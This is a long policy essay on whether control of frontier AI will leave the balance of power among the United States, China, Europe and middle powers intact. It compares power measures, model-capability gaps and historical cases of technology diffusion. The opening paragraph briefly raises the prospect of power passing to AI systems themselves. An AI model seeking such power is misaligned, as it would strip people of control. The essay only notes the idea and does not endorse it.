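# Will the Balance of Power Among North America, Europe and Other Major Powers Persist if They Keep the Most Capable AI?

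## What would it mean for the balance of power to persist?

The balance of power is the distribution of economic, military and political capability among states, including whether any one state can dominate the rest. Artificial intelligence now bears on that distribution. A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models, and Chinese developers are close behind. Because the United States and China also have the two largest national economies, some people expect AI to leave the balance roughly unchanged. Others expect one country to get far ahead, Europe to become dependent, or power to pass from governments to companies or to the AI systems themselves.

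Power among states is relative, so if every major economy doubled in size, the balance would stay the same. The balance can also persist when shares of world output change, since a few percentage points shift between states in most decades without upsetting the order of states. It fails to persist if one state becomes able to dominate the others, or if a country or bloc that is now a major power stops being one.

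### Poles, resources and influence

Scholars of international relations describe the balance of power by counting poles, which are states clearly more capable than the rest. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Scholars disagree on the present count, in large part because they count different things as power. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind, 2024) argues that China's rise has made the world bipolar, and the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong dated the start of bipolarity to 2019. Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2023 that the world is multipolar. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *Unrivaled* that the United States will remain the only superpower.

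One can also count poles in AI alone. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal says the AI world is bipolar, but that the middle powers (rich or large states other than the United States and China) hope to make it multipolar by gaining an edge in chips, energy, data centres or talent. This count need not match the count of poles in world politics, because a state could lead in AI and still lack the army, money or allies needed to be a pole in the wider sense.

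"Power" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use the first, defining national power as the sum of the resources and capabilities that a nation can draw on to pursue its goals, whether diplomatic, informational, military or economic. The second, in the political scientist Robert Dahl's classic 1957 definition, is getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. A nation can have much more power in the first sense than in the second. The United States, for example, had many times the resources of North Vietnam but did not get its way there.

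The same gap between resources and power exists with AI. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which concludes that building human-level AI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The state would have to apply the technology to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail. A count of models or chips therefore measures only a country's resources.

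### Two ways to measure national power

The simplest measures of power add up what a country has. The most common is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The academic Correlates of War project compiles the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. China ranked above the United States on this index throughout the 2000s and 2010s. The index's components suit the industrial wars of the last two centuries better than software, so frontier AI would raise a country's score mainly through the electricity its data centres use.

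*The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) argues that gross measures of this kind mislead because they leave out costs. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to eat, and the state has to police it, school it and care for it in old age. A government can spend only what is left on competing with other states. By most historians' estimates, China had the world's largest economy when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, but nearly all of its output went to feeding the people who produced it.

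Beckley's remedy is a balance sheet, with a country's assets on one side and its liabilities on the other. As a shortcut he multiplies GDP by GDP per person. The first factor stands for size. The second stands for efficiency, including military efficiency, as a contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains. Written out, the index is

GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population.

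If two countries have equal output, the one with half the people scores twice as high. Because the index squares output, a country that grows 10 percent relative to its rivals, with no change in population, gains 21 percent on the index. An AI boom would affect this measure about twice as much as it would affect GDP.

The choice of measure decides the ranking of the three largest economies. The IMF's forecasts of October 2025 for the year 2026, as Statistics Times (2026) reports them, put American output at $31.8 trillion and the European Union's at $22.5 trillion. China's comes to about $20.6 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for the lower prices that people pay in poorer countries, Statistics Times puts China $11.7 trillion ahead of the United States, at roughly $43.5 trillion. Output per person is $92,883 in the United States and $49,879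 in the EU, according to Statistics Times' *GDP per capita of European Union* (2026) for the European figure. For China, division by a population of about 1.4 billion gives some $14,700 at market rates and $31,000 at PPP. With the American value set to 100 on each line, the results are these:

| Measure | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market exchange rates | 100 | 71 | 65 |
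| GDP, PPP | 100 | 95 | 137 |
| GDP × GDP per person, market exchange rates | 100 | 38 | 10 |
| GDP × GDP per person, PPP | 100 | 68 | 46 |

China comes first on one line and last on the other three. On the second line it looks like a superpower that has already overtaken America, but on the third it has a tenth of American strength. Newer forecasts do little to resolve this difference. The IMF's October 2026 figures, which appear in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), are $32.64 trillion for America and $21.55 trillion for China. They raise China's output at market rates from 65 to 66 percent of America's.

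None of the four lines is right for every purpose. PPP suits things that a state buys at home, such as soldiers' labour, construction work and electricity, while market rates suit things that trade at world prices, such as advanced chips. Beckley's index corrects a real error but can overcorrect. India and Britain each produced about $4.0 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank data in World Report Now's *GDP, current US$*. Because India has some twenty times as many people, Britain scores some twenty times higher on the index, but it is hard to believe that Britain is that much more powerful.

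The European column needs its own caveat because the EU is a union of 27 states, each with its own armed forces and foreign ministry. Germany, the largest member economy, produced $5.1 trillion in 2025, about a sixth of the American total. Europe is a great power only to the extent that its governments act together, and no index based on output measures how far they do.

### The technology in question

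Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models keep improving, so a developer that stops improving its own falls behind the frontier within months. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all American, as the largest sources of innovation.

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A country needs it both to build a model and to use that model across its economy or army. By May 2025, according to Segal's figures, the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters.

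Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad. They are the main way a leading state tries to keep its lead.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because the developer has published its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer cannot take them back after release.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Without access to the leader's parameters, a follower can use distillation to gain some of the abilities the leader paid to develop.

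Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Definitions differ in strictness. CNAS requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which a system could reach well before it could replace most office workers. Forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive may just be using different definitions.

### The persistence argument

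People seldom make the full case that AI will leave the balance of power roughly as it is. The persistence argument below is a reconstruction of that case from claims they usually make separately. It has five premises.

1. The states that hold frontier AI are already the strongest.
2. Leads among these states fade, because rivals copy and because adoption is slow.
3. Nuclear deterrence limits what a military lead can achieve.
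4. Allies share in the leader's gains.
5. Governments control the companies and their AI.

If all five are true, AI adds to the strength that powers already have, and no single holder pulls far ahead of the others. Slow adoption matters because a one-year lead in the laboratory gives little advantage if factories and ministries need ten years to put the technology to use. Deterrence matters because a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability) can still devastate an enemy whose other weapons are far better. Sharing among allies helps Europe keep its position. Government control keeps states the main actors, since a model built in California adds to American power only if Washington can direct it, or at least tax it and forbid its misuse.

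Each premise has serious opponents. The United States and China together produce more than 42 percent of world output, Voronoi calculates, which supports the claim that AI has gone to powers that were already strong. But the EU is richer than China at market exchange rates and builds few frontier models. Segal challenges the idea that leads fade by describing a future in which advanced models speed up the development of their successors and followers never catch up. RAND, an American research institute, calls such a self-reinforcing lead a decisive economic advantage once a rival can no longer recover from it. On alliances, Clancy and Naugle warn that nations without AI of their own accept the risks of a foreign supply chain. Segal also contrasts more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal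 2025. Spending of that kind means that companies have the expertise, though it does not prove that they are out of control.

The premises are also in tension. For no major power to get far ahead of the others, AI capabilities have to spread among them, so Chinese developers must be able to copy what American developers do or discover it themselves. For the current major powers to stay ahead of other countries, those capabilities must not spread much further. But other countries can use the same channels that major powers use to copy one another. When a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model close to the American frontier, a ministry in Brasília can download it as easily as one in Beijing.

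An obvious reply is that compute is harder to spread than knowledge. Brazil may have the model and still lack the chips, electricity and capital to run it at scale or train the next one. This is plausible, but a shortage of chips also constrains China, which is why the United States restricts chip exports to it. The reply works only if China can meet these requirements and Brazil and India cannot, and nothing guarantees that this will remain the case. Training costs could rise until only one country can pay them, or better methods could put the most capable models within reach of dozens.

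The strain is not fatal, because a country can have AI without using it to catch up. If AI raised every country's output by 10 percent, all the ratios in the table would stay the same, however widely the models had spread. Outsiders close the gap only if they gain proportionally more than the leaders do. Poorer countries have sometimes managed that with older technologies by skipping steps that the pioneers had to pay for. It is unclear whether they can do so with AI, which requires so much capital. Segal reports that the middle powers are betting that diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy, will matter as much as inventing it. If they are right, Europe can keep its position without building frontier models, and so can a number of countries that are not major powers today.

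### Three comparisons that can come apart

Whether the balance persists also depends on which countries one compares. "North America" here mostly means the United States, since Canada, with an economy of $2.3 trillion in 2025, belongs with the middle powers. The United States and its allies may hold their position relative to the rest of the world even as the United States gains or loses ground against China or Europe.

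A simple example shows how these can diverge. Suppose AI raises American output by 20 percent and leaves output elsewhere unchanged. The United States and the EU together now produce 44 percent of world output at market exchange rates, according to Statistics Times, and their share would rise to about 47 percent. A strategist in Washington who thinks in terms of alliances would say that the West had slightly improved its position. But the American economy would go from 1.5 times the size of China's to almost 1.9 times, a large shift in the central rivalry. The EU's output would fall from 71 percent of America's to 59 percent, and its score on Beckley's index from 38 percent of America's to 26 percent, so policymakers in Brussels would say the balance had not persisted.

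Other combinations are just as possible. China could catch up with the United States while Europe adopted American models well enough to keep pace with both. Then the transatlantic balance would hold, but the allies' joint advantage over China would shrink. The balance between the United States and China depends almost entirely on how fast leads in AI fade and on what nuclear weapons deter. Deterrence hardly affects the balance between the United States and Europe, which depends mostly on the terms on which the leader shares its technology.

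Europe's economic output could hold up while its position weakened. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI sovereignty, meaning its control over its own AI, by how much of the computing power available to it is its own and how many of the frontier models are its own. They compare this with air power. A country that buys good fighter aircraft it cannot build has a real air force but relies on the seller, and a country that flies from another nation's airfields can lose the use of them. Similarly, a Europe that ran its hospitals, banks and armies on American models might match American growth every year yet become less and less able to refuse an American demand.

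## Who has the most capable AI, and how large are the gaps?

The argument that the balance of power will persist starts from the claim that the states with frontier AI are already the strongest. In late 2026, this is true of the United States, whose companies build the best public models, and nearly true of China, whose best models trail by two to seven months, depending on the test. It is not true of the EU, a major economy whose developers are further behind.

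### The regions compared

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, had the highest score of any public model on the Progress Index, a general measure of capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Both scores come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), as summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The next three open-weight models also come from Chinese companies (Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai), according to Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

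Older figures make China look weaker. For 2024, Segal counted 40 notable American models, 15 Chinese and 3 European, but the count does not measure how good the best ones are. The table gives the latest regional figures, though several are a year or two old.

| Region | Best public models | AI compute | Private AI investment, 2024 | Top AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | the frontier | about 75% | $109 billion | 32% |
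| China | 2 to 7 months behind | about 15% | $9.3 billion | 37% |
| European Union | 6 to 12 months behind (all Europe, 2025) | 5% (all Europe) | a small share of the world total | few |
| United Kingdom | as for the EU, apart from Google DeepMind | part of Europe's 5% | $4.5 billion | few |
| Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf | none near the frontier | about 5%, shared with the rest of the world | – | at most 31%, shared with Europe and the rest of the world |

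Segal's compute shares for May 2025 give the United States five times as much as China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that implies a much wider gap, with Huawei producing only 4 percent as much processing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Segal's ratio covers chips already at work in clusters, including Nvidia chips in China, while the other covers new production by one company on each side. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter export controls, which gives it a reason to stress their effects. Another estimate in the paper, of about eleven to one, assumes that Washington will tighten them.

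Chinese developers are short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, so electricity is not the obstacle.

The gap in model capability is far smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, while GPT-5 scored 150.

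The American lead over China is even larger in private investment, at nearly twelve to one. The investment figures and the researcher shares in the table come from CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*, which warns against taking that ratio at face value because the Chinese state spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. If only a tenth of that went to AI, that would be $9 billion a year, about as much as all private investment in Chinese AI in 2024.

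China already leads in researchers. CFR calculates that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the last ten years continues. China also receives nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents, but this is weaker evidence because many patents are worth little. Segal stresses that the United States attracts the most talented researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier. Both can be right if China has more people near the top and the United States has more of the very best. But the American lead would then depend on attracting foreigners, and restrictive immigration policy could end it.

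### Europe and the middle powers

Europe is behind in every column of the table. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), estimates that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe's share of AI computing infrastructure is 5 percent. That share counts all computers located in Europe, including some owned by American companies.

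The record of Mistral, the leading French developer, fits the estimate. Its Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scores 121 on Epoch's index. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 126 and the June 2023 version scores 122, so Mistral took about a year to get close. Europe is also not ahead of China in open-weight models, where Mistral has competed hardest. In late 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* judged that no American or French release matched the top Chinese ones, and the four leaders a year later are all Chinese.

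Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Epoch lists its models as American because Google owns the company. Counting models by where their researchers work would credit Britain with some of the most capable ones. Britain received $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, a twenty-fourth of the American total.

The United States and China together had about 90 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. Subtracting Europe's 5 percent leaves about 5 percent for Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and all other countries. This remainder mixes two estimates and could easily be off by a few points. Even so, none of these countries comes close to rivaling the United States or China in compute.

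None of them has a developer at the frontier either. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs pursuing frontier AI. The United Arab Emirates tried early, when Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in 2023, but that model scores 104 on Epoch's index, about 20 points below GPT-4, which came out the same spring. The Emirati company G42 and the American companies Microsoft and OpenAI are now building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi as a joint venture, which will raise the Gulf's share of compute. Japan and South Korea matter more as suppliers, because their companies make some of the technology inside the most advanced chips.

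### How to calculate a gap in months

The basic calculation is simple. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes the score of an open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model (one that users can reach only through its developer's service) with the same score, and counts the months between them:

gap = date the open model reached a score − date a closed model first reached it.

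Raschka used a similar method on a fixed version of the Progress Index, so that changes to the test would not distort comparisons over time. He counted from the day a developer published a model's weights. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. This kind of gap drops whenever a strong open model appears and then grows by a day each day until the next one, so it is correct to describe Kimi K3.1 Pro as either two or three months behind, depending on the date.

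The measured gap also depends on which date is used for a model's release. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised its weights for 27 July, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind, but using the announcement date would reduce that to about 84.

Epoch avoids the sudden drops by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. To test for significance, Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of its test results, and it counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these re-estimates. When it required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

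The same gap in months can also mean a larger gap in ability if AI improves faster. Epoch's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If frontier models began improving twice as fast and open developers stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to about 16 points.

A gap of four months already matters in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February. In April, two other American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has ever measured, and GLM-5.2 had not caught up with them.

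### Why estimates differ

GLM-5.2 is a useful example because several groups tested it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared it with American models overall and in hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports GLM-5.2's result on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Each lag below is the time from the American model's release to June 2026.

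| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Tom's Hardware) | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 2 months |
| General index of Artificial Analysis (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
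| Long hacking exercises (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |

The model fell further behind as AISI made the task longer. This weakens the smaller estimates, since long tasks are closer to real work. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for hacking is also at the upper end. In October 2026, its *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

In *How far behind are open models?*, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on 9 public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on 8 benchmarks whose questions developers could not see. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests, which would inflate their public scores.

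Developers' own comparisons deserve even more caution. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind those two. But it came only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

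Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because American companies publish open-weight models too. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. China also has closed models, and if one of them were better than Kimi, the open-weight gap would overstate China's lag. This made no difference in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 on Epoch's index, slightly less than the 152 of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, which came out the same day.

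It is hard to tell whether China is closing the gap with the United States. After the launch of Kimi K3, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described China as rapidly erasing the American lead, and Interconnects thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for earlier models to 4–7. Yet Epoch's estimate of the general gap had risen, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

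Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models in September 2026. It measured ability by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but one fitted trend is weak evidence for that forecast, particularly as Mozilla advocates open models. Mozilla's findings on hardware requirements are more solid. Kimi K3 needs 64 or more specialised chips in the configuration that Mozilla lists, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top. For a ministry or company with little hardware, the practical gap is therefore larger than four months.

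### Models that the companies keep to themselves

All these estimates leave out models that the public cannot use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a little over 40 organisations and withheld it from everyone else because of its hacking ability (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). The company expected competitors to release models with similar abilities within 6 to 18 months. In August it disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that it had no plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

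The effect on the gap depends on what Chinese developers hold back. Suppose a given level of ability becomes public in the United States A months after an American company first reaches it internally, and in China C months after a Chinese company does. If the public gap is G months, the gap between the best internal models is about

G + A − C.

With a public gap of three months, the internal gap would be six months if American companies waited four months to release their models and Chinese companies waited one. These delays are illustrative. Secrecy widens the American lead only if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do.

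Little is public about C. Anthropic revealed Model 2 in a report on the risks of its own models, and Chinese companies publish much less about the risks of theirs. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of China's 13 top AI labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. Anthropic also believes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary. The analysis firm RedMonk, as summarised by @IT, found that companies across the industry now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. But a proprietary model need not be secret, since customers can use Alibaba's largest models and outsiders can test them.

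A Chinese company could still have a much stronger model that it hasn't released. The shortage of compute makes this less likely, since a developer that has to turn subscribers away has little computing power to spare for a large model that brings in no revenue. A is probably larger than C, and the American lead is probably longer than the public estimates suggest, though no one outside the companies can say by how much.

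### How many powers are at the frontier?

Which countries have the most capable AI depends on how far behind the best model they can be and still count. If they can't be behind at all, only American companies qualify. If they can be six months behind, China also qualifies on most public tests, though not on the longest hacking exercises and perhaps not if one counts companies' internal models. Europe qualifies only if the limit is extended to as much as a year. A six-month lag matters little to most businesses, which adopt new models slowly, but it can matter a great deal to an intelligence agency looking for weaknesses in a rival's networks.

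The United States has the most capable AI and China is close behind, so the first premise holds for the two strongest states, whose rivalry matters most to the balance of power. Europe is also a major power, but it has no frontier AI of its own.

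## Do technological leads turn into national power?

The American lead of a few months over China, and of up to a year over Europe, affects the balance of power only if the United States can turn it into output, weapons or influence. The second premise of the persistence argument is that such leads fade before they bring much power, because rivals copy the technology and adoption is slow. Countries that invented a technology have often gained less from it than countries that used it well, which supports this premise. But the countries that used it well sometimes overtook those that invented it, and that changed the balance of power.

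### Ding's diffusion theory

An older explanation of how technology shifts power among states focuses on leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals in the 1890s. In this account, the country whose firms make the breakthroughs gains a near-monopoly, and the profits support its rise. A government that believes this will fund frontier research and try to keep discoveries from leaking abroad.

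The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that widespread use matters more than invention. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. The gains arrive late, often decades after the invention, because firms have to reorganise their work and enough people have to learn the new methods. A country therefore most needs what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training systems that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers, whom a few brilliant scientists cannot replace.

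A modest productivity gain across many industries can raise national output more than a large gain in one. Doubling productivity in an industry that makes up 3 percent of the economy raises national output by 3 percent, while a 10 percent gain in industries that make up 60 percent of the economy raises it by 6 percent.

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first, which began in the late eighteenth century. Leading-sector theorists credit its textile mills and steam engines, while Ding credits the spread of machinery through many trades. Ding attributes that spread to Britain's large number of mechanical and civil engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. This case does little to decide between the theories, because Britain led in both the new industries and the spread of machinery.

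The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a better test. Germany made the famous breakthroughs in chemistry, but the United States became the most productive economy. Ding argues that this happened because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing, and American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to Chang Che's summary of Ding's book in the *New Yorker*.

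In the third industrial revolution, Japan never overtook the United States, although it dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s and leading-sector theory implied that it would. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, including its service industries, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

### Objections to Ding's reading

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply, Daniel Drezner objects that people recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, so Ding's theory explains the past better than it forecasts. Ding answers that researchers can measure generality early, for instance by counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. The objection matters less for AI than for most technologies,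 since the same model can already write software, read contracts and translate.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a deeper objection, that Ding does not specify in advance which training systems work. If institutions are judged good because diffusion followed, no evidence could disprove the theory. Ding concedes that the institutions have varied, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says their function has stayed the same. This only partly answers the objection. However, his book also compares software engineering education with the spread of computers across many countries, which is a fairer test than three famous cases.

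David Kang argues that Japan was too small to catch up. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output reached 71 percent of America's, and its output per person about 85 percent. These figures must use different measures, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and an economy 71 percent as large would then have had roughly 140 percent of America's output per person. The 71 percent figure probably uses market exchange rates, when the yen was very strong, and the 85 percent figure probably uses PPP. At PPP, Japan's economy would have been little more than 40 percent as large as America's. Its failure to overtake the United States therefore needs less explaining than Ding suggests, and the third case is weaker evidence than the second.

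Even if Ding is right, slow diffusion preserves the balance of power only if it is about equally slow everywhere. In 1790, according to figures in CNAS (2021), Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing output and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Conquest was a cause as well as a result of these shares, since colonial rule also held back Indian industry. Still, power shifted because some countries adopted steam engines and factories much sooner than others, although neither was a secret in 1850.

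### What it takes to adopt a new weapon

Michael Horowitz has a similar theory about military innovations, called adoption-capacity theory. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, explains his view that who gains from an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Organisational change includes new training, new careers and new ideas about how to fight. Three of his cases show that different combinations of these requirements favour different states or groups.

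| Innovation | Financial cost | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | very high at first, lower later | small | rich states first, then a few others |
| Aircraft carrier warfare | high | large | very few navies |
| Suicide bombing | low | large | newer groups such as al-Qaeda, but not the IRA or ETA |

Britain's experience with the aircraft carrier is the clearest example of an inventor falling behind. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918. Britain was better than anyone else at fighting with battleships, so its admirals first thought of carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields whose planes carried out attacks themselves,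 which transformed naval warfare. Britain had the ships and the money, but its success with battleships made it harder to see what carriers could do.

Most countries never tried to copy carrier warfare and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at a much lower price. A state that cannot match a rival's technology may therefore be able to reduce the value of that technology.

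In 2018 Horowitz described two futures for military AI. If civilian companies kept driving progress, the technology would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. If the computing power became too expensive for all but the richest states and companies, the strongest would pull further ahead. Both have since happened. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but comparable open-weight models follow within months. In Horowitz's terms, building frontier AI costs a great deal of money, while using it well requires mostly organisational change. The United States has an obvious advantage in building it, but not necessarily in using it well.

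### Why some weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since the late nineteenth century. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, yet it matched the new design within three to five years. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

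In the late 1990s, China began work on a stealth fighter comparable to the American F-22. China's economy and military budget were growing far faster than Imperial Germany's had, and its spies stole foreign designs on a large scale. Even so, after twenty years its aircraft was still inferior to the F-22. The evidence ends in 2018, so it doesn't cover how Chinese fighters compare today.

Gilli and Gilli give two reasons for the difference. First, copying now takes a highly specialised industry. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Second, engineers learn much of what they know from experience and cannot write it down, so nobody can steal it from a computer. Even the original maker can lose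 this tacit knowledge. The US Navy spent ten years and more than $90 million learning to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because few records remained and almost all the experts had left.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that *Dreadnought* was easy to copy because it combined existing technologies, whereas stealth took new research. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli reply that the ship's turbines and gunnery equipment were new, and that the F-22 also built on earlier stealth aircraft. Farley's other argument, in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), is harder to answer. Export controls and intellectual property law also slow copying, so the complexity of weapons may explain less of China's difficulty than Gilli and Gilli think.

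Frontier AI models have so far been more like *Dreadnought* than the F-22. Chinese developers match them within months, with far less compute. Followers can catch up quickly because models are software, much of the research is public, and developers can train a new model on the outputs of a leading one (distillation). The argument that complexity makes a technology hard to copy applies better to the most advanced chips and to weapons that combine AI with sensors, engines and secure communications. The United States could therefore lose its lead in models quickly but keep a lead in the systems that use them.

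### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years, the United States was the only country with a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. It first tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1949. Today's lead in AI is much smaller.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States some benefits. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Afterward, the bomb let Washington defend Western Europe cheaply. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet army remained much larger than any in Western Europe. The bomb may also have discouraged Moscow from shooting at the planes that supplied West Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948 and 1949.

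The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from starting the Berlin blockade. It also did not prevent communist governments from taking control across Eastern Europe, including in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or save the American-backed side in the Chinese civil war. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy that would have kept the Soviets from building their own bomb.

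The United States gained little influence from its nuclear monopoly, partly because its arsenal was small. It had about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. The bomb was also of little use for most of what Washington wanted. A threat to destroy Moscow over the make-up of the Czechoslovak government would have been hard to believe. Horowitz's theory helps explain why the United States still adopted the bomb successfully, since nuclear weapons demanded little organisational change.

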